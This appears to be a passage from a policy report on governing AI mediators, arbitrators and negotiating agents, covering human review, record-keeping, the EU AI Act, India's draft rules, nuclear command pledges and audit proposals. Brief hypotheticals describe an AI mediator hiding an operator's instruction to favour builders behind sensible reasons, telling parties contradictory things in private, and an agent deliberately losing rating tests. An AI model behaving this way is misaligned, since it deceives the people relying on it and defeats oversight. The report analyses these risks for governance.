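A reviewer needs the documents themselves, rather than the AI's account of them, and enough time to read them. The reviewer also needs the power to reject a proposal without being penalised for missing a quota. At two minutes each, one person can approve 200 proposals in six hours and 40 minutes. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 200 in the same time takes seven or eight people. The extra staffing cost explains why a service might prefer two-minute reviews, particularly since Chen and colleagues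 found that even a nominal review makes the public see a decision as fair.

Better AI could make reviewers less attentive. If only one proposal in 500 contains a serious error, a reviewer who handles 200 a day will go days without seeing one. Airport security has a similar problem, so some airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to keep staff alert and measure how many they catch. A mediation service could plant errors in proposals in the same way and remove them before the parties see them.

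### Reviewers who absorb the blame

A reviewer who has little chance of catching an error can still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. They have limited control over an automated system, but they protect the system and its owner from blame. The human mediator who signed the school's proposal fits this description. The service can say that a qualified person approved the proposal, although the service gave that person two minutes to review it.

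Defenders of human review can reply that a signature gives at least one person a reason to be careful. A professional who could lose their licence may refuse to sign anything they haven't read. This is a fair point when reviewers can refuse without risking their work. A partner in a law firm can insist on an extra hour to read, but a contractor who is paid per proposal and easily replaced probably cannot.

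It would be fairer to assign responsibility according to control. A reviewer who had an hour to read the report but did not open it should answer for the error, but if the service allowed only two minutes for the review, the service should answer for it. In the second case, the service's staffing records would matter more than the reviewer's signature.

### Reasons, records and an appeal

A decision-maker can give reasons without revealing how it reached the decision. For example, "the repair will cost $900, so the school should pay most of the bill" is a reason that anyone with the engineer's report can refute without knowing anything about how the model works.

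Good reasons can also hide the real cause of a decision. Suppose the mediator's operator had told it to favour builders, who bring the service most of its business. The mediator could still write a sensible paragraph about the gutter that gave no sign of the instruction. A complete record of the computation might help an expert find a fault, but the school could not learn from it why $14,500 was fair. People who appeal because they think the decision was wrong mainly need the reasons and the evidence, while those who think the process was biased or broken need records of how the system ran.

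For the school's dispute, those records would include:

- the documents exactly as the AI received them, including the scanned text;
- the model version and the operator's instructions;
- the proposals the mediator discarded;
- the delegate's limits and every change to them;
- the human reviewer's edits and the time spent on the file.

The scanned text would show whether the number was already wrong when it reached the model. Slaw's *Mediating the Unexplainable*, a column on human mediation of disputes about AI, also recommends gathering documentation of the system's purpose, training data and limitations, and using a joint expert where possible. The expert matters because a school may be unable to interpret even a full set of logs.

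The model law does not require anyone to disclose such records. UNCITRAL leaves disclosure to other law, though it mentions operation logs as an example. It also accepts that the parties may be unable to get them from an outside supplier. Courts can reduce this problem through the rules of evidence. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline. A court could draw the same conclusion about a mediation service that kept its logs but refused to produce them. If the service never kept logs, the court would first have to decide that it should have kept them.

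### Confidential mediation without secret errors

People speak more freely in mediation if nobody can later use their words against them. The school might tell the mediator privately that it needs the gutter fixed before term starts, and the builder could exploit that deadline. Many human mediators destroy their notes for this reason. An AI mediator that keeps every message creates a record that no human mediator would have.

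That record could end up in court. Alston & Bird's *Your AI chats may be used against you* describes a Chancery Court case in which a chief executive's ChatGPT conversations became central evidence that a company had deliberately breached a contract. In United States v. Heppner, a federal court in New York refused to treat documents from a public AI platform as protected lawyer's work product, partly because the platform's terms allowed disclosure to the authorities. Mediation has its own confidentiality rules, so these cases do not settle how courts would treat an AI mediator's logs, but they give parties a reason to read the mediator's terms before confiding in it.

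Strict secrecy in mediation can also keep people from proving misconduct. In Cassel v. Superior Court (2011), a client accused his own lawyers of pushing him into a bad settlement. California's Supreme Court held that he could not use their private discussions about the mediation as evidence against them. Similarly, the Singapore Convention lets a court refuse to enforce a settlement after serious misconduct by the mediator, but the proof may lie in a session nobody is allowed to describe.

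One option is to delete all records of the mediation. This fully protects candour, and it may be the right choice where a leak could endanger someone, as in a case involving domestic violence. But it also makes it impossible to prove that an AI mediator privately told the parties contradictory things, which is among the worst things it could do.

Another option is to keep the technical record and delete the conversations. This would work well for the school. The engineer's report existed before the mediation, and such documents generally do not become secret just because someone uses them in mediation. The report, the scanned text and the model version could establish the misreading without revealing what either side said in private. A court might still have to admit the mediator's proposal as evidence.

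Investigating a complaint about private messages requires a record of the conversations. An independent custodian could keep them, encrypted, for a fixed period after the settlement. If a party made a specific allegation, a neutral inspector could read both sides' sessions and report only whether the mediator had told them contradictory things. Even a "yes" would reveal something about the sessions. A prosecutor or business rival might also demand the files while they exist, so the custodian would need legal protection against such demands as well as good encryption. With both safeguards, keeping a sealed record seems better than deleting it for most commercial disputes, because a company that wrongly pays $14,500 has more to gain from an investigation than to lose from one inspector learning the most it would have paid.

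## Existing rules and proposals for governing these systems

Most binding law on AI in disputes concerns systems that help someone decide a case. Much less covers AI mediators, and almost none covers AI delegates or AI military advisers. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but its main duties for dispute resolution do not apply yet.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, allows high-risk uses under strict conditions and regulates the rest lightly. One high-risk category covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also covers AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", meaning the resolution of disputes outside the courts.

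The Act's preamble limits this extension to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Under the same passage, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it does not create duties by itself, so the passage strongly discourages AI judges and arbitrators without clearly banning them.

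The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories in May 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that arbitration usually falls inside the category because an award binds the parties, and that mediation usually falls outside because its outcome does not bind anyone by itself. A system can be high-risk even if it never recommends a result, as long as it helps with the legal or factual analysis. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts, which the draft guidelines also treat as relevant to arbitration:

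| High-risk | Outside the category | Exempt because the AI's part is minor |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasons | Transcribing a hearing | Sorting new claims by type |
| Drafting small-claims decisions from templates | Building a timeline from the evidence | Improving the style of a finished judgment |
| Choosing precedents and suggesting how they apply | Assigning cases to judges by workload | Checking a judge's draft for overlooked facts |

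The Commission considers what all the parts of a system do together. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator builds a timeline, which alone would not make it high-risk, but it also analyses the issues and drafts the award. It would almost certainly be high-risk if the Act applied to it. A tool that only checks a draft already written by a human arbitrator would be exempt. The Act therefore regulates tools less strictly when they leave the first judgment to a person.

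The provider of a high-risk system must test it, manage its risks, document how it works, keep it traceable and make human oversight possible. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For dispute-resolution tools, the provider does this check itself. An arbitrator who uses the system must oversee it, among other duties. Someone who believes a resulting decision has harmed their fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the AI's role.

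These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

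One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the Act, but only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only postponed the requirements, which still demand too much of high-risk systems. The homeowner from the earlier examples might complain of too little protection, because arbitrators can use drafting tools for another year before the Act's testing requirements apply.

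### What the Act leaves out

Tools used by the parties and their lawyers fall outside the dispute-resolution category. Excluding them makes sense for software that helps a lawyer write a submission, but less sense for an AI delegate, which can commit its principal to a bad deal in seconds.

Most AI mediators also fall outside the category, on the theory that people can refuse their proposals. But if a biased mediator steers a homeowner into signing an agreement to pay $13,000, the homeowner owes the money just as if they had lost an arbitration. Providers of these mediators must still make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

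The Act can apply outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside it. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, it is unclear what this means for arbitration. The Act might cover an American award because one party is European, an arbitrator lives in Europe, or the winner wants to seize assets there.

The draft guidelines also count arbitration institutions among the bodies that resolve disputes. The same article objects that institutions usually only administer cases, while the arbitrators decide them. This objection is fair for an institution that only sends out notices, but weaker for one that builds an AI system, gives it to the arbitrator and advertises the result.

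Final guidelines would not settle these questions either. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines will remain non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### Laws that already require a person

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if the person explicitly consents or if it is necessary for a contract, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This right is probably the strongest existing rule against an AI deciding consumer disputes alone. It does not protect companies, and it may not help an individual if a person reviews the AI's decision before it takes effect.

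Some arbitration laws, including France's code of civil procedure and Spain's arbitration act, allow only natural persons (human beings) to serve as arbitrators. The French rule was written with organisations in mind, and an organisation named as arbitrator may only organise the case. France does not automatically extend this rule to international arbitration, so two foreign companies arbitrating in Paris might be able to avoid it. These laws also do not establish how much of the work a human arbitrator may leave to a machine.

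### India's draft regulations

On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published 57 draft regulations on AI in courts. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* calls them the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and the human decision-maker alone is accountable. Anyone who submits AI-generated output as independent evidence must disclose where it came from. The draft otherwise contains almost nothing on how lawyers and parties may use AI.

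The draft regulations bind nobody until the court adopts them, but the court's July ruling against invented precedents already binds lower Indian courts. *Beyond the Courtroom* argues that arbitration should not simply copy the regulations, because the lawyers, the arbitrators and the institution have different duties. It would let arbitrators use AI to prepare timetables, first drafts of procedural orders and chronologies of undisputed facts.

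Summaries of the parties' arguments are harder to classify because they resemble clerical work but can determine which argument an arbitrator notices. In a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, 66% of respondents supported using AI for such summaries, while 77% were comfortable with using it to calculate damages, costs and interest.

Arbitration also gets less public scrutiny than court proceedings. In December 2025, a court in Abu Dhabi ordered a law firm to pay AED 282,508 after the firm cited legal authorities invented by AI. In a confidential arbitration, people outside the case might never have learned of the mistake.

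### Professional guidelines

Arbitrators and mediators have written their own guidelines faster than legislators have passed laws. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center published seven principles for using AI in arbitration in 2024. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators has a guideline on the use of AI, with a template order. For mediation, the International Bar Association issued guidelines in June 2025, and ICFML, which certifies mediators in the Portuguese-speaking world, published a guide that November. The International Mediation Institute has consulted on a draft code that also covers AI.

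Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, by a mediator who is helping to write Brazil's national guidelines, finds that these texts largely agree. They call for human supervision, an understanding of the tools, protection of confidentiality, and checks for bias and errors. They also favour some disclosure but differ on how much.

| Text | Applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Resolution 615/2025 | Courts | Binding on the judiciary, but not on private mediators |
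| India's draft regulations | Courts | None until adopted |
| SVAMC guidelines | Arbitration | Advisory |
| CIArb guideline | Arbitration | Advisory, but arbitrators can turn its template into a binding order |
| IBA and ICFML guides | Mediation | Advisory |
| International Mediation Institute code | Mediation | Draft |

Brazil's resolution prohibits court systems that hinder human review. Private mediators there work with general principles and few concrete rules.

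The mediation guidelines assume that a human mediator is using AI. In court, a judge can check the software's output, but *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot* points out that a mediation has no separate reviewer, so the mediator is the human in the loop. If a company replaces the mediator with an AI system, it also removes the person the guidelines expect to supervise that system.

### Emergencies and the military exclusion

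The AI Act has another high-risk category for AI that evaluates emergency calls, sorts patients by urgency or decides where to send emergency services. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a chatbot that assesses the severity of mental health crises in this category, but not a system that forecasts floods or wildfires. A system that helps decide where to station firefighters before a fire is also in the category, but it qualifies for an exemption if human analysts and the commander evaluate its suggestions.

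An AI system that recommends evacuating a town might fall outside the category that covers dispatching emergency services, because an evacuation is not clearly a dispatch decision. Yet an evacuation affects more people than the dispatch of one ambulance.

The EU AI Act, the world's most detailed AI law, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore would not cover the AI advisers in the nuclear simulations.

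### Pledges on nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have promised in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues report. Israel and North Korea have not. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for such control. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia did not support it, and such resolutions do not bind states.

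The pledges mainly cover the final decision. A president could keep them while an AI system estimated the enemy's intentions, left out the option of talks and recommended a strike. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. That wording would still allow an analyst to forward an AI's assessment after a quick glance.

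Other countries also have no good way to check whether a state is keeping its promise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with missiles covered by a Cold War treaty. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI, because examining a model does not reliably show how it will behave, and a government can replace the model after the inspectors leave.

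Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, discuss confidence-building measures as an alternative that reduces risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. For example, two rivals could tell each other which stages of their nuclear decision-making involve AI. A government might lie, but even an honest exchange could reveal that the two sides understand "human control" differently. This cooperation would also have to begin at a bad time, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

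### Informed choice and a human alternative

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) requires both parties to opt in before its AI drafts an award. A stricter rule for consumer disputes would require companies to get consent only after a dispute begins and to offer a free human alternative, so that they could not rely on a clause that consumers had accepted without reading.

Offering a human alternative costs money even if few people use it. If a human decision costs $300 and one in five customers chooses it, the average cost per dispute rises by about $60, which is a lot when the typical claim is for $200.

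A company could also follow the rule but make the human route too slow to be a real choice. If the AI takes a day and the human takes six months, a customer who needs the $200 will pick the AI. A time limit for the human route would help, but the company would have to employ more people to meet it.

### Disclosure of the model, instructions and supplier

Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and online platforms to disclose which agents they block and why. Weinberg wants comparable transparency from AI used in public deliberation. If applied to mediation, such transparency would require an operator to name the model and its supplier, and to reveal the instructions that guide the model's proposals.

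The names would be easy to publish and would show a homeowner that the builder's agent, the homeowner's agent and the mediator all run on one company's model. The instructions could reveal a hidden preference for paying clients, but operators may consider them trade secrets.

Publishing the instructions would also help people cheat. A builder who reads that the mediator proposes the midpoint between the parties' stated limits would know that exaggerating their own limit moves the proposal in their favor. The operator could publish the names and let an independent inspector read the instructions. Parties would have to trust the inspector, but they would have better grounds for trust than they have now.

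### Equal accuracy for different participants

The Habermas Machine's developers argue that its reward model should predict everyone's preferences equally well. An evaluator could test this by asking people to rank several drafts, then comparing their rankings with the model's predictions. If the predictions were right for 75% of native English speakers but only 65% of other participants, the simulated election would represent the native speakers better.

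Such a test needs a lot of people. With one prediction per person, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n ≈ 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 336

Here 0.7 is the average accuracy and 0.1 is the gap. If a group makes up 2% of the population, an evaluator who recruits at random needs almost 17,000 participants to find 336 members of that group. Targeted recruitment is cheaper, but someone still has to decide which groups to test, and people may not want to reveal their ethnicity or immigration status.

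Equal accuracy can also be misleading, since a provider could achieve it by making predictions worse for the majority. The rule would also need to set a minimum accuracy for everyone. Weinberg proposes a different test: an AI summary must preserve dissenting and uncommon views about as well as people working without AI do. A tool that failed could not be used in public deliberation. This comparison is fairer, since human summaries lose views too. But nobody can carefully summarise 15,000 responses, so people would have to summarise a sample by hand.

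### Mediators chosen jointly or run by public bodies

Parties to arbitration often choose the arbitrator together, and they could choose an AI mediator the same way. Each side would list the systems it accepts, and the platform would use one on both lists. This would stop a company from imposing a system that favours it.

The method is cheap if several independent mediators already exist. However, a builder with hundreds of disputes knows which system gives builders the best results, while a homeowner with one dispute has to guess. Published statistics on each system's settlements would reduce this advantage, but they would be hard to interpret if some systems attract stronger cases.

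Weinberg favours public alternatives and compares private control of deliberation tools to privatising the machinery of elections. A public platform would not depend on one vendor's prices or terms. Public institutions already run some large consultations with AI, including Taiwan's vTaiwan and Engaged California, whose first topic was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

Public bodies struggle to recruit and pay the technical staff they need. They may also have a stake in the result. For example, a city that wants to build a homeless shelter should not have sole control over the summary of its residents' objections. A public platform could also end up renting its model from one of the private companies it was meant to replace.

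### A baseline agent for every party

A baseline agent would be a free, tested negotiating agent for people who cannot afford one, much as legal aid provides a lawyer. A tenant could use it when the landlord's agent makes an offer. Pattison and colleagues defend people's right to use agents, but that right does little to help someone whose agent is useless.

Someone must pay for the agents and for repeated testing. Other businesses would bear costs too. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question may create 20 times as much web traffic as a human user.

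A free baseline agent would not make the two sides equal, because the landlord could still buy a better one. Liang and Xu found that even two copies of the same model can divide a profit very unevenly. The proposal is best judged as a minimum level of support. If the free agent saves a tenant $300 that they would otherwise have given up, it has helped, even if the landlord's agent is stronger.

### Credentials that match similar agents

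A platform could instead pair agents of similar ability, as chess websites pair players. It would first need to identify each agent. Pattison and colleagues propose digital credentials for this, built on existing login and identity standards. A credential would show that a real user had authorised the agent, and could hide the user's name where the user would be entitled to anonymity.

The credential would also need to include a rating so that agents could be matched. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the Habermas Machine uses to score statements, could calculate ratings from agents' results against each other. These ratings would be less reliable for an agent that does well as a buyer but badly as a seller, or that beats one supplier's models but loses to another's. A company might also have its agent lose test negotiations on purpose so that the agent would meet weaker opponents.

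Matching works best in markets with many traders. It works poorly for disputes, because a homeowner who owes a particular builder money cannot ask for a different builder with a weaker agent. The platform could require the builder to use a weaker agent, but companies would resist this and could move the negotiation elsewhere.

Legislation on agents is at an early stage. Pattison and colleagues describe their work as close to Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he released as a discussion draft in June 2026.

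### Independent audits

An auditor could check whether an AI mediator favours paying clients by testing it with invented disputes and reading the operator's instructions to it. Mathen and Sharma want governments and international bodies to make such audits a condition of contracts for AI used in peacebuilding. Auditors would look for bias and possible misuse and publish their findings. The buyer could cancel the contract if the supplier failed to meet the standards. Weinberg proposes that public institutions create their own audit units and renew a contract only after a meaningful audit.

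Governing these systems through contracts avoids the wait for new legislation, but it requires buyers to insist on rights they already have. Weinberg reports that public institutions routinely waive their right to audit algorithms or use it poorly, partly because they lack people who understand the technology.

An audit covers only the version tested, so its certificate may be worthless once the supplier changes the model. A serious programme would therefore repeat its main tests after each update, which is affordable for automated tests but much less so for trials with people. Contract conditions set by public bodies would also not cover private companies that use AI in disputes with their own customers.

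Weinberg wants the OECD or the International Organization for Standardization to help develop certification, as international bodies have done for election technology. Certification could extend to private operators if courts or insurers required it, but it might also shut out small suppliers that cannot afford it.

### Limits by stakes and reversibility

Another approach is to give AI more freedom where errors are small and easy to reverse. *Toward a Science of Intent* requires agents to have greater confidence for more severe actions, and the AI Act applies a rough version of this idea by regulating arbitration more strictly than mediation. Rivelli goes further by keeping AI out of the justification of ethical and policy decisions altogether.

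A simple calculation shows how such a limit could work. The expected saving from reviewing one decision is

saving = c × p × L × (1 − r)

Here p is the chance of a serious error, L is the loss it would cause, c is the share of errors a reviewer would catch, and r is the share of the loss that an appeal could recover. Suppose p is 5%, c is 50%, r is 60% and a review costs $50. Reviewing a $200 claim then saves $2 on average, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing a $20,000 bill saves $200 on average. If no appeal is possible, r is zero and the average saving rises to $5 for the claim and $500 for the bill.

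The formula doesn't work for decisions such as a nuclear strike, because no sum of money represents the loss and nobody can estimate the chance of error. An absolute limit makes more sense for such decisions.

Even in ordinary disputes, reserving human decision-makers for high-stakes cases could be unfair to poorer people. Their claims tend to be smaller, so AI would decide them, while people with larger claims would get a human. A $200 loss can be more serious for a tenant than a $20,000 loss is for a company. A rule could classify evictions, wages and benefits as high-stakes whatever the sum, though this would raise costs for many of the people who most need a cheap decision.

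### Standards for peace processes

Mathen and Sharma find few enforceable rules for AI in peace talks and make eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | Who would lead |
|---|---|
| Task forces on AI and conflict resolution, with members from conflict regions | UN, OECD, African Union, EU and similar bodies |
| Independent audits | Governments, technology companies, international agencies |
| Minimum safety standards before use | States and international bodies |
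| A fund for AI in conflict resolution | UN |
| Global purchasing guidelines | Governments, international charities, UN agencies |
| Defences against disinformation | Civil society, technology platforms, monitoring bodies |
| Digital infrastructure and AI education | Governments and development agencies |
| Local participation in designing tools and managing data | Developers, international charities, peacebuilders |

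The safety standards would be binding. Before a tool reached a conflict zone, reviewers would check it against human rights and humanitarian law, and testers would try to misuse it for surveillance or manipulation. The testing matters because a system that collects villagers' grievances could help a government find its opponents. The fund would give priority to data quality and tools in more languages, and make special provision for places with little access to the technology.

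The recommended legal review includes distinction and proportionality, the rules about whom armed forces may attack and how much harm they may cause. These rules are useful for a system that might guide a drone, but they help little in judging whether an AI summarised refugees' views correctly.

The larger difficulty is that purchasing rules cover only the tools that the UN and cooperative governments buy. They would not apply to a warring government that privately asks a chatbot to improve its draft treaty. States at war may also sit on the bodies that write the standards. Timing is also a problem, because mediators cannot wait two months for a safety review if a ceasefire is possible this week. Approving a small set of tools in advance would avoid this delay, though the tools might be out of date by the time a crisis came.

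### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Main role of the AI | Stakes | Failure it addresses | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in with a human alternative | Drafting or deciding | Low to high | Consent without a real choice | Yes, by the AAA for business disputes |
| Disclosure | All roles | All | Hidden aims and shared suppliers | Partly; the EU requires disclosure that a system is AI |
| Equal accuracy | Mediator | Medium to high | Misread minorities | In research |
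| Joint choice or public operation | Mediator | Low to high | A biased operator | Public consultations yes, joint choice on paper |
| Baseline agent | Delegate | Low to medium | No agent, or a very weak one | On paper |
| Matching credentials | Delegate | Low to medium | Unequal agents | Identity technology exists, matching is on paper |
| Independent audit | All roles | Medium to high | Hidden bias and manipulation | Rarely done well |
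| Limits by stakes | All roles | All | Errors nobody can undo | EU law, but not yet applied to disputes |
| Peace-process standards | Adviser or mediator | Very high | Misuse and unequal access | Mostly on paper |

A proposal that has been tried has not necessarily worked. The AAA's opt-in rule shows that an institution can offer parties a choice, but there is no evidence yet of how well parties understand that choice.

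### Where the proposals conflict

Openness conflicts with confidentiality, because people confide less if they expect an auditor to read their private sessions. If auditors test with invented disputes first, they need real conversations only for specific complaints. Mathen and Sharma want auditors to publish their findings, but in peace talks, a published weakness could help someone sabotage the negotiations. The auditor could tell the supplier and the parties immediately and inform the public after the supplier has fixed the problem.

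Requiring human review of every case can make small claims too expensive to pursue. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each file adds $25 to every case. That hardly matters in a dispute over a $20,000 bill, but it may be more than a customer will pay to recover $50. A cheaper rule for small claims would require human review of one case in ten, chosen at random, and of every case in which someone requests it. The random reviews would add an average of $2.50 per case and could reveal a fault that affects many people. They would miss most individual errors, so requesting a review would have to be free and easy.

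Treating citizens equally by giving each of them a baseline AI agent can increase dependence on one company, because the simplest way to do it is to sign a single contract with one supplier. That supplier's model would then represent millions of people, all of them exposed to its weaknesses. Approving several agents and letting people choose would spread the risk, but testing them would cost more and some people would choose badly.

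The human alternative may be easier to justify when its other benefits are included. It gives customers a real choice and keeps experienced people in work who can review the AI, train beginners and take over if the supplier withdraws its model. A government deciding whether to subsidise the human should count these benefits, even though a company looking at one $200 claim considers only the $300 it must pay that person.
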